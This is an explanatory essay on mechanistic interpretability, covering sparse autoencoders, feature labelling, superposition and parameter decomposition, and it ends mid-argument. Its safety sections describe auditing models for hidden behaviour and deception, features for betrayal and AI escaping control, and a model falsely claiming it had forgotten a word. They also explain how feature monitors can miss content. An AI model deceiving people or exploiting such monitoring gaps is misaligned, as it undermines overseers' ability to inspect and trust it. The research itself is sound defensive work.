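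There is considerable evidence that networks represent many things as directions, that layers can hold these directions in superposition, and that some directions are much easier to interpret than individual neurons. A researcher who trains sparse autoencoders can accept all of this and still doubt both that networks represent everything as directions and that a direction with a definite role must also stand for something familiar.

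What a loop counter's value means depends on the program that uses it. Suppose a program raises a number to the fifth power by repeated multiplication and counts the multiplications done so far. When its counter holds a 2, two multiplications are done. In a different program that reads through a list, a 2 in the same place would mean the second item. Nobody could tell which meaning applies from the number or the user's input, because the first program's counter passes through 2 on every input. One has to look at the program. A network might likewise use a direction to represent an intermediate quantity that corresponds to nothing in the text it reads or writes.

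Researchers who label features from the texts that activate them most would probably miss a direction like this or call it uninterpretable. Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is its use suggests another approach, which is to treat a feature's meaning as its use in the network. That use may vary between computations. In one computation, a feature may mark nouns in general as singular or plural, even though the texts that activate it most suggest something narrower.

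The counter is weaker support for holism than it first appears. A reader needs only the few lines of the loop to understand it, however long the rest of the program is, as molecularism predicts. The example does refute the idea that every useful part has a meaning in terms of inputs and outputs alone.

The idea that each feature represents one simple concept is hard to apply, because it is unclear which concepts are simple. If "dog" is simple, "greyhound" may be too, and it is unclear whether a network should have a direction for each. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with room for more entries in its dictionary might learn nine, such as "red circle" and "blue square", and so memorise the combinations without finding the colours and shapes that make them up. With unlimited room, it could learn one entry for each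 example in its data. That dictionary would be perfectly precise but explain nothing. The man in Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", who forgets nothing, makes a similar mistake when he gives each number its own name and cannot see that this is the opposite of a number system.

A label can also seem to explain a model's behaviour while leaving out how the model produces it. A model might recognise Arabic using an Arabic feature, but that feature could be a simple check for Arabic letters or the result of a long computation that includes grammar. Both would have the same label in a dictionary of features. To tell them apart, a researcher has to study what feeds into the feature.

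### Knowledge that no part contains

The strong feature hypothesis would also fail if a network knew things it did not represent anywhere. Daniel Dennett's essay "Styles of Mental Representation" argued against the assumption that a system which knows something must contain an explicit record of it, as a spreadsheet contains a figure in a cell. Knowledge can also be tacit, which means it is present in how a system behaves but is not written down anywhere inside it.

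A chess player choosing a move may well picture the board, but must still decide what to do on that imagined board, which is much the same problem as before. If applying a rule always meant looking up a representation of it, using that representation would require a further rule, and so on without end. At some point the system must simply act in the right way. A network might therefore move knights correctly through a collection of small habits, without any feature that represents how a knight moves.

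AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, shows that a system can plan effectively without any one part that represents the plan. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Some of its evaluations of a position can be read from the network. But when it chooses a move because a very deep search gave better results on average, the reasons for that choice exist only in the search as a whole. A language model probably does not contain a literal search of this kind, but the possibility of planning without such a part still matters to the safety debate. Bacteria similarly behave in ways that spread their genes, although nothing inside them represents that goal.

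Tacit knowledge is a reason to doubt that a dictionary of components is complete, but much less of a reason to doubt its individual entries. For example, a biologist can state in a sentence what each molecule does when a bacterium senses sugar. An atomist about components could accept everything Dennett says and add that some of what a system knows is not in any component. An inspector can therefore still search components for an example of something worrying, since many interesting things do have explicit representations that current methods can find. But the argument is a reason to doubt that such a search can guarantee nothing worrying is there.

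It is not known how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit, meaning stored without giving each fact its own direction. Models can recall facts for which nobody has found a feature, and researchers interpret this in opposite ways. Researchers at Anthropic, who had trained a dictionary of 34 million features, speculated that there might be orders of magnitude more. That follows if a model can store a fact only by giving it a direction. But if some facts are tacit, the missing features may not exist, and a larger dictionary would fill up with increasingly specific combinations of the features already found.

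### Representation by the model as a whole

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about whether a trained network represents the thing it makes predictions about, as a climate model represents the climate. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that it does, but largely as a whole. He thinks people confuse a functional conception of representation with a relational one, and that deep learning models represent their targets in the relational sense. In the latest version of the paper, from March 2025, he adds that we generally have no good reason to believe this representation breaks up into "stable, local subrepresentations".

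This is a claim about the evidence, so a single well-documented part with a stable meaning counts against it, at least for the network that contains the part. Kästner and Crook (2024) describe one such case in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. Chris Olah and colleagues found a group of units in the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Tests with natural images could not rule out that the units detected particular curved objects, so the team used artificial images and found that the units responded to curves whatever the colour or filling. Tracing the connections back to the input, through five layers and about 50,000 weights, the team found that simple edge filters feed units for lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. One member of the team then set the weights of a new network by hand according to this description, and the new network responded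 to the same images in much the same way.

The last step makes this strong evidence, because a network built from a badly wrong description would be unlikely to behave like the original. But the curve detectors are in the early layers of an image network, where only a few steps separate a unit from the pixels and anyone can recognize a curve. They show that local representations exist, but not how common they are in the middle of a large language model.

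In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory takes a view closer to the feature researchers' view that directions in a language model's embedding space carry content. He also distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from the contents of its activations. If this distinction holds, Duede could be right about weights and wrong about activations. For example, a direction may stand for plural nouns on every input, while the network's knowledge of how plurals work is spread over thousands of weights in many layers.

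Networks may also lack a unified whole for their parts to belong to. Freeborn, in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, proposes that they often rely on disconnected components, each of which works for part of a subject. A network can fit its data in many ways, and training usually finds a patchwork of such components first. Once the predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to replace it with anything more general. Unification typically requires a strong preference for simple solutions and a subject with regularities to discover. Contrary to holism, one component of a patchwork could be explained without the rest of the network, but a dictionary of components might need several entries for what people regard as one concept.

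A narrower version of Duede's claim holds even in these cases. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, compares networks with linear statistical models. In a linear model of house prices, the multiplier on floor area is the amount an extra square metre adds to the predicted price when everything else stays the same, however many other multipliers the model has. In a deep network, no single number has this role. Even in the toy network, switching $x_1$ on raises the output when $x_2$ is off and lowers it when $x_2$ is on.

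Kieval acknowledges that researchers can look for meaningful features inside a trained network and test whether the network uses them. He replies that these methods don't serve his purposes, because they explain the model and not the part of the world it models. A biologist who learns that a network relies on some feature of a protein does not yet know whether proteins work that way. He proposes building scientific theory into the network's architecture from the start, which gives scientists some reason to trust that its internal representations follow real structure. The claim that there is no good reason to believe in local representations is therefore now too strong if it is about what the network itself uses, but it is more defensible if it is about what scientists can learn about the world by interpreting a network's parts.

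### Studying models from the top down

Someone who thinks meaning belongs to the whole network might stop studying its parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend something close to this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They class large AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise begin with properties of the whole model and put less effort into reverse-engineering it from the bottom up.

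They also argue that an advanced model is too large for a short explanation to capture fully. Its weights fill terabytes, and a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could presumably have been far smaller. A short explanation can cover the main patterns, but it will omit the rare cases that no simple rule handles, and those are often the dangerous ones.

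They also cite past results in interpretability research. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when researchers tried a different dataset. A team at DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-weight model used for one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind announced that it was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, after sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

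These failures are poor evidence that a part's meaning is its use in the whole network. In the BERT and DeepMind cases, the weights stayed the same and the inputs changed. These cases show that a label that fits one set of inputs may not fit another, which could be true even if a component depended on very few of its neighbours. The autoencoder result concerns one tool on one task.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep much of their behaviour when engineers remove entire layers, and infer that the organisation between components matters more than any single component. The finding could as easily support the opposite conclusion. If every part took its meaning from all the others, removing a whole layer should disturb every remaining part. But much of the behaviour survives, which suggests that many parts do not depend heavily on the missing layer.

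They favour representation engineering instead, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to high-level properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or suppresses them. Hendrycks and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack, and to remove knowledge with dangerous uses. This top-down method is closer to the bottom-up study of parts than the contrast between them suggests, because a pattern across many neurons is often a direction in a layer's activations, and someone who labels that direction "honesty" has interpreted a component. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as a kind of mechanistic interpretability.

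They wrote some months before Hendrycks and Hiscott and started from the same comparison with the life sciences, but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They want to understand how a trained system works as a whole, and they complain that the usual tools for explaining AI provide only separate fragments, such as which words or pixels influenced one decision. Biologists face a similar problem with organisms. They break a function into smaller ones, find the parts that carry these out, and then check whether the parts together produce the original behaviour. On this view, researchers come to understand the whole by studying its parts, provided they put the parts back together, as Olah's team did with the curve detectors.

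That example also bears on the argument from size, because nobody needs to describe 50,000 weights separately if they follow a few recurring patterns, as when many units do the same thing for curves at different angles. An entire model would still take far more than a paragraph to explain, as physiology does.

Kästner and Crook give an example of a rare failure that was explained by inspecting a network's parts. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, and knowing that the label influenced the result does not explain why it did. The explanation came from a systematic study of the model's internals, which found neurons that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows about these neurons can easily explain the mistake and predict how CLIP will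 treat other written labels. This single case does not show how many other rare failures an inspection of parts would miss.

Kästner and Crook grant that a network's functions may not correspond to its neurons or layers, and that the relevant parts may be circuits or patterns spread over many units. They regard decomposability as a matter of degree, and think researchers can find out how far a particular network divides into parts with separate functions only by trying to decompose it.

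## The case that parts can be read one at a time once the right features are found

Olah's team explained the curve detectors by taking them apart. Olah expects this approach to work far more widely if researchers first find the right features. He argues that a network with interpretable features can be broken down into individual weights, each of which a reader can understand as a link between two features. For example, a positive weight from a "wheel" feature to a "car" feature means that wheels count as evidence for a car. To read that weight, a person needs the two features' labels, the weight's value and some idea of how strongly each feature usually responds.

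Proponents of this position accept what rescaling and rotation show about raw weights. A weight of 0.0173 means nothing until someone says what it connects. But they deny that the explanation then has to continue through the rest of the network. What activates the "wheel" feature depends on thousands of earlier weights, and proponents claim that one short label can sum up their combined effect.

The toy network shows how the right features could make single weights easier to interpret. In the original units, the output is $h_1 - 2h_2$, and the −2 makes sense only to someone who knows that $h_1$ equals 2 when both inputs are on. In the other basis, the output is $a - b$, where $a$ means "at least one input is on" and $b$ means "both are on". Each weight now makes sense alone, because $a$ is evidence that exactly one input is on and $b$ is evidence against it. A reader still has to look at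 both weights to see that they cancel exactly.

### Too many inputs to check

Olah's main argument is that there is no other practical way to understand a large network. A text of only ten tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about $10^{47}$ forms, so nobody can learn what a language model does by going through its inputs. Most of those texts are gibberish, but Olah, who once put a good deal of effort into the idea of studying only realistic inputs, now thinks that these also vary in too many ways. In any photograph, for instance, an arbitrary object could be entering the frame from any side.

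Studying the weights avoids this problem at first, since there are finitely many of them, but weights act on activations, and a layer has far too many possible states to examine. A layer with 1,000 features, each either on or off, has $2^{1000}$ possible states, a number with more than 300 digits. A list of 1,000 labels can describe all of these states if each feature means the same thing whatever the others are doing, but not if each feature's meaning depends on all the others.

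The argument shows what understanding a large network would require, but a network might not meet that requirement. A holist could accept every step and conclude that people will never fully understand large networks. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) say they see no way to understand or search such a space *unless* it divides into independent parts.

Olah thinks explaining a network will be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large computer program, so he can agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that a network cannot be explained in a paragraph. He also distinguishes features from modules, the larger blocks into which programmers divide their code. A program written as one giant function would be hard to read, but he thinks one whose memory did not divide into variables with coherent meanings would be far worse.

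### Why neurons looked like the right parts

Neurons were the obvious candidates for these parts, at least in layers with an activation function such as max(0, ·), where the choice of axes matters.

Suppose two features have strengths $u = 1$ and $v = 2$. If each has its own neuron, max(0, ·) leaves both values unchanged. If instead one neuron carries $u + v$ and the other carries $u - v$, their values are 3 and −1, and the function turns the −1 into 0. A later layer that uses these outputs to recover the features gets $(3 + 0)/2 = 1.5$ for $u$ and $(3 - 0)/2 = 1.5$ for $v$, so the difference between them is lost. Giving each feature its own neuron avoids this loss, so training may favour that arrangement. Olah compares this to the way a processor that works on whole bytes encourages programmers to store one thing per byte.

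This is why a privileged basis matters to people who want to read neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such a basis is necessary for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, but does not guarantee that features line up with neurons.

Many neurons in the early layers of image networks turned out to stand for one thing, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A member of the team scored a sample of neurons for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that he could not even guess what it represented. Earlier work had often made neurons look more interpretable by showing only the inputs that activated them most. Those inputs may all concern one subject even when the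 neuron also responds more weakly to several others.

### From neurons to directions

To find out whether superposition could produce such neurons, Elhage and colleagues built small networks in which they knew the true features. In one experiment the network had to squeeze 20 features into five dimensions and then restore them:

$$x' = \max(0,\ W^\top W x + b)$$

Here $x$ lists the strengths of the features, $W$ compresses them and $W^\top$ expands them again. When the features were often active, the network stored only the five most important. When they were rarely active, it stored more than five, at angles that made them overlap. Without the max(0, ·), it never stored more than five.

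Three features stored in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show why rarity matters. Each feature below has strength 1 when it is active.

| Active features | Readings along the three arrows | After max(0, ·) |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly because max(0, ·) removes the negative interference. When two are active, it recovers half of each, and when three are active, it recovers none of them.

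Elhage and colleagues also found that networks can compute with features in superposition, at least in simple cases. They conclude that a trained network may be an approximate version of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. This suggests defining a feature, without relying on human concepts, as whatever would have its own neuron in a large enough network. The definition is meant to exclude arbitrary mixtures, such as "car or cat", but nobody can build the larger network to check. As of 2026, Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis about large language models, partly because the methods for finding features can produce interpretable ones even where there is no superposition.

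If the superposition hypothesis is right, the parts to read are directions, and there are more of them than neurons. Anthropic's researchers first hoped to avoid searching for these directions by training networks without superposition. Bricken and colleagues abandoned this approach after finding that neurons could remain polysemantic even when only one was active at a time. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally likely contexts each lead to a different next word. If the neuron marks one context, the network predicts that word with certainty but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, which gives an average error of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron marks two contexts together, the network always has to guess between two words, and the average error falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training on next-word prediction favors the polysemantic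 neuron.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The team instead used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from ordinary networks. They ran the language model on a large amount of text and recorded eight billion activation vectors from one layer. The autoencoder then learned to rebuild each vector from a few features.

Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ and calculates a strength for each feature in the dictionary:

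$$f_i = \max(0,\ e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The weights $e_i$ detect feature $i$, and the constant $c_i$ sets how much evidence it takes to switch the feature on. The second half, the decoder, adds up the active features to make a copy of the vector:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is an arrow of length 1, and this arrow is the direction that researchers go on to interpret. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small:

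$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures the error in the copy. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily this penalty counts. The arrows need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise make the penalty tiny by pairing tiny strengths with very long arrows.

When several descriptions of a vector are equally accurate, the penalty determines which one is chosen. For example, three arrows of equal length set 120 degrees apart add up to zero, so a vector equal to the first arrow can be described exactly as 1 of that arrow, or as 1.5 of it plus 0.5 of each of the others. The strengths add up to 1 in the first description and 2.5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which uses a single feature.

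The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If one feature with a true strength of 1 explains the whole vector, training minimises $(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the estimated strength is 0.9. Some newer designs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

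Bricken and colleagues chose a weaker method than mathematicians have for this kind of problem, because a very powerful one might recover features that the network itself cannot extract from its activations. Their encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the network could plausibly use whatever the encoder can find.

No one has a direct measure of whether training has found features that people can interpret, so Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use the training objective as a proxy. Researchers also choose the penalty and the size of the dictionary, and different choices can produce different features.

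### Naming features and testing the names

Training produces a list of features without names. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active, and a person or a language model proposes a description. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested such descriptions with a method that OpenAI researchers had introduced. A language model reads only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on other texts. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

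Scores varied among the first few features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that description was useless for prediction. On average, the features scored higher than neurons and directions from older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last. The researchers suggest that features near the output are often easier to describe by their effects.

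Researchers test those effects by steering, which means setting a feature to a chosen strength and checking whether the model's output changes as the label predicts. Templeton and colleagues studied a feature that responds to mistakes in computer code, including misspelled variable names and division by zero. The model produced an error message for correct code when they turned the feature up, and with the feature turned far down, it gave the result that faulty code would have produced without the mistake.

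The agreement between a feature's label and its effect is good evidence, because the autoencoder learns only from a layer's activations and has no information about what later layers do with them. Its training therefore can't have built in the match. But researchers often push a feature to several times its normal maximum, and an edit can change a model's answer by a route that the model does not normally use.

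### What the first dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron in the layer responded similarly. A scorer who did not know which samples came from neurons gave neurons a median score of 0 and samples of feature activity a median of 12. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

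Bricken and colleagues also checked how much of the layer the features accounted for. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy raised the model's prediction error 21% as much as deleting the layer did. A dictionary of 131,072 features reduced this to 5.5%. They warn that these percentages may make the method look better than it is, because each further gain needs many more features. They leave open whether models are really made of features or features are only a convenient description.

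Seven months later Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Some features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

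Some features also seemed to mark steps in the model's reasoning. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model has to get from Bryant to Los Angeles, then California, then Sacramento. The five features whose removal most affected the answer were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was about his team's biggest rival, the features for California and Los Angeles mattered little. Olah's position predicts this, since each feature keeps its label while the question determines which features the model uses. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method showed no interesting intermediate steps.

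### What researchers use dictionaries for in 2026

Later work has made high scores for labels weaker evidence than they seemed. As a control, Bricken and colleagues had trained an autoencoder on a version of their model with randomly shuffled weights. They found features for single words but could make little sense of the others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a more recent comparison in which trained and randomised networks got similar average scores in several settings. A good average score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the network has learned.

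Dictionaries have also done worse than simpler tools on tasks where the target is known in advance. In one test that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, the task was to make a model answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated directly from differences in average activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation on autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the dictionary may not be the only reason for the gap. After similarly disappointing results in 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority but continued to study models' internals with other methods.

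These results are stronger evidence against the dictionaries than against the idea that parts can be read separately. A concept such as "French" may involve several features, each with a clear meaning, and a single direction that combines them could easily steer the network better than any one of them. Still, autoencoders would probably have done better if they had found the parts that the network uses.

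Autoencoders do better when researchers don't know what they are looking for. To steer a model directly, researchers must first choose a concept and collect examples of it. A dictionary of features takes a lot of computing to make but little to search afterwards. When Templeton and colleagues had only a few examples of a concept, the directions they calculated from those examples mostly failed to steer the model, even where features worked. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend autoencoders for exploration, and more direct methods when researchers have already chosen a target.

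One such use is auditing models for hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on models that have such behaviour. One of its tools gives an AI agent the labels of features that were active while the model processed 50 prompts. Before the agent receives the labels, another language model filters out features that concern only syntax and places in the text where the active features do not fit together. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar use in checks for bias, where auditors trace a difference in how a model treats groups to particular features, then change those features to test the link.

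Researchers have also combined features with other tools or replaced them. Anthropic's team later built attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influence one another on a single input. This was a retreat from the hope of finding one reading of each weight that holds for every input. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied these graphs mainly to avoid interference weights, the connections that exist only because features overlap. Other groups train a language model to describe activations in plain words, usually starting from a copy of the model they want to explain. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which such tools did not help predict a model's behaviour beyond what its written output already revealed.

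### Safety by listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues had a more ambitious goal, which was to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. Behavioural tests can't provide this confidence, but if researchers could list every feature in a model, they could make statements about all of its parts, and perhaps show that it contains no mechanism of a certain kind. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

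They proposed something subtler than checking that the list has no entry for deception, because any model that understands the world has to represent unpleasant things, including deception. The aim would be to show, for example, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits.

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet included features for biological weapons, sudden betrayals, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. When Templeton and colleagues asked the model about itself, one of the active features was about artificial intelligence escaping human control. This could have an innocent explanation, such as the model using the feature to say that it has been trained to be harmless. They conclude that researchers should ask when these features are active, rather than whether they exist.

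One of their own cases shows how this might help. They told the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it said that it had. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they strengthened this feature, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. Strengthening a feature for honesty had the same effect.

A list can rule something out only if it is complete. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were probably far from complete even for the one layer that Templeton and colleagues studied, and they left up to 35% of the variation in that layer's activations unexplained. With the methods of the time, finding every feature in every layer would have taken much more computing power than training the model did. Rare features are the hardest to find. A feature active once in 100 million tokens would appear only about 80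 times in eight billion examples. The plan also assumes that the model represents everything important as a direction, which critics of the strong feature hypothesis deny. Barez and colleagues regard that assumption as a useful approximation in some settings and cite several kinds of representation that do not fit it.

Even a feature that is on the list can fail to respond. One cause is absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over part of a general one. For instance, a feature for biological weapons might not activate on a text about anthrax because a separate "anthrax" feature already carries that information. An inspector who monitored only the general feature would miss the text. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent.

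The labels would also have to hold in untested situations. Templeton and colleagues saw some encouraging signs: features learned from text also worked on images, and a feature for security flaws responded both to general discussion of such flaws and to faulty code. The second result suggests that a dictionary trained on writing about a danger might also contain features that respond to the danger itself. They describe these observations as very preliminary and say their work did not show that any feature was useful for safety.

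## The case for making new parts: decomposed weights and sparsely connected networks

A dictionary of features describes a layer's activations, but the weights turn one layer's activations into the next. Finding a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't show which weights produce it or which ones respond to it. A transcoder comes closer because it imitates what a layer computes, but it is a much wider network with its own weights and may produce the same results differently. People who hold the third position agree with Olah that parts can have local meanings. They doubt that the architecture supplies those parts, or that activations alone reveal them, so they make new parts.

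Researchers can make new parts by splitting the weight matrices of a finished network into simpler pieces or by training a new network in which most weights are zero. Someone who trains a sparse network may understand its parts well but still know little about the model that people use.

### Splitting a matrix into simple pieces

Researchers call the pieces parameter subcomponents. Each one is a rank-one matrix, which means that it measures the incoming activations along a single direction and writes the result along a single outgoing direction:

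$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad Wx \approx \sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

Piece $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

In the toy network, the four weights from the inputs to the hidden units are all 1. They split into one piece for each input:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

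The rows correspond to the hidden units and the columns to the inputs, so one piece adds $x_1$ to both hidden units and the other adds $x_2$ to both. But the original matrix is rank-one, so a single piece could instead add $x_1 + x_2$ to both units. We can't tell from the four numbers alone which description is better.

Choosing between such descriptions requires a standard. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, start from three conditions: the pieces must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. They add a fourth condition, that removing any combination of the pieces not needed on an input must leave the output nearly unchanged. After training, the pieces rarely add up exactly to the original weights, so they keep the difference as an extra piece,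 which the network should never need.

### Testing which pieces an input needs

To apply these conditions, the team trains a second network that estimates which pieces matter where. It takes the model's activations on a text and gives each piece a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. A piece with importance 1 must stay on. If the importance is 0, the model's output should stay the same whether the piece is on, off or partly turned down. During training, the method replaces each weight matrix with

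$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1,$$

and penalizes any change in the model's predictions. Another penalty keeps the importances low, so that the second network marks a piece as needed only if the predictions suffer without it.

The toy network shows why the method has to try many combinations. On the input 1, 1 its output is 0. Removing both pieces also gives 0, because nothing then reaches the hidden units, so a test that switched off both at once would wrongly suggest that the network needs neither. Removing only one piece, or halving both, gives the wrong output, 1. The network gets 0 on this input by cancelling a count of two, and it uses both pieces to do so.

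Trying combinations also rules out a form of cheating. Someone could invent a separate piece for each text in the training data, design it to reproduce the model's output on that text, and mark it as important only there. One extra piece could then make the pieces add up to the model's weights. This decomposition would need only one piece per text, but it would be a lookup table and wouldn't explain how the model works. It fails when the test switches on pieces invented for other texts, because they disrupt the output.

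If a decomposition passes, explanations of single inputs can be combined into larger ones. The pieces needed for one text can stay on together with those needed for another, and the model will still process each text much as before.

The first version of the method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, introduced sparsely used pieces that sum to the original weights. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, chose the settings $m_c$ at random. Random settings seldom produce the most damaging combinations, because on average they turn down pieces with opposite effects by similar amounts. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added adversarial ablation, in which a search procedure adjusts the settings step by step to damage the output as much as possible. The search can ablate only what the decomposition has marked as unneeded, so any damage is evidence that the marking was wrong.

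### The pieces of a small language model

Most earlier work of this kind was on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights that they had trained on a large mixed collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and the model needed about 205 of them per token on average.

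Many of the pieces have roles that are easy to name. One in an attention layer responds to "and", "or" and "but", and another to forms of "it". The pieces also extend across units built into the architecture, such as attention heads. In this model, two pieces spread over several heads of one layer together account for much of the attention to recent tokens, and removing one of them greatly reduced that attention. By contrast, many models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers usually treat such a head as one part with one job.

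To compare the pieces with transcoder features, the team gave a language model several texts that activated a piece or feature and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. When the team ignored pieces with very low importance, the rest did about as well as features from transcoders trained in the usual way. The team also varied the number of pieces allowed from half to four times the original. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly with the size of the dictionary.

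The pieces reproduce the model only approximately. With all of them on, the average prediction error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the pieces marked as needed, 205 per token, the error was between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had reached that level after 8 to 12% of its training, so those pieces leave out a good deal of what it learned.

If a piece has a meaning of its own, an engineer should be able to predict what happens when it changes. The team tested this on a piece that is active mainly on the first characters of emoticons. They changed only its output direction, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, although conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The team calls the example cherry-picked, since few behaviours depend on such a small and separate group of pieces.

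### "The princess lost her crown"

After the words "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that could produce this prediction and traced the connections between them.

When they simply switched everything else off, they needed only six pieces, which formed two paths. One path starts at "princess" and carries information about gender forward to the next token, where it raises the probability of "her". Removing its last piece from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other path starts at "lost" and makes a pronoun of this kind more likely to follow the verb. The six pieces gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. They also worked when the team replaced "princess" with "lady".

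Under adversarial ablation, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six pieces are enough to produce the word if everything else is off, but they cannot suppress the other parts of the model that favour different words. The team repeated the search with adversarial ablation and kept 150 pieces. This larger set is still incomplete, since adversarial settings lowered the probability to 0.443. For "The prince lost", the search kept 160 pieces, 95 of which were also among the 150.

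The example gives some support to each side. The pieces on the main path make sense individually, and many pieces do the same work in both sentences. But fully explaining one easy word takes at least 150 pieces, and the team did not try to explain them all. Even pieces made to be simple can also be polysemantic. One of the six responds to several unrelated things, including female names and what seem to be scientific contexts.

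Adversarial ablation also exposed weaknesses in the decomposition as a whole. The standard measure of the change in the model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of search to 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues think they can improve on this, but they don't want complete robustness. A strong enough search can add up tiny stray effects from many idle pieces, and a method that had to withstand this might reject decompositions most people would accept. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

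They also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is. Their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another on a particular prompt, but not the rule that determines this influence, so nobody could compute the model's output from a diagram alone.

The method may also have trouble separating some mechanisms, because it relies on different pieces mattering on different tokens. A commenter on *Interpreting language model parameters*, the team's summary for an online forum, argued that the most important circuits may be useful on many tokens, and that a circuit behind serious deception could be active much of the time. A member of the team replied that the method can find pieces that are nearly always on, such as those for attending to recent tokens. But he expected it to have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

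### One weight that does two jobs

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights. Olah and colleagues once made the same assumption and have come to doubt it. They give the example of a network that has to double two features but has only one dimension to store them in. If the two are rarely active together, it can store one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers:

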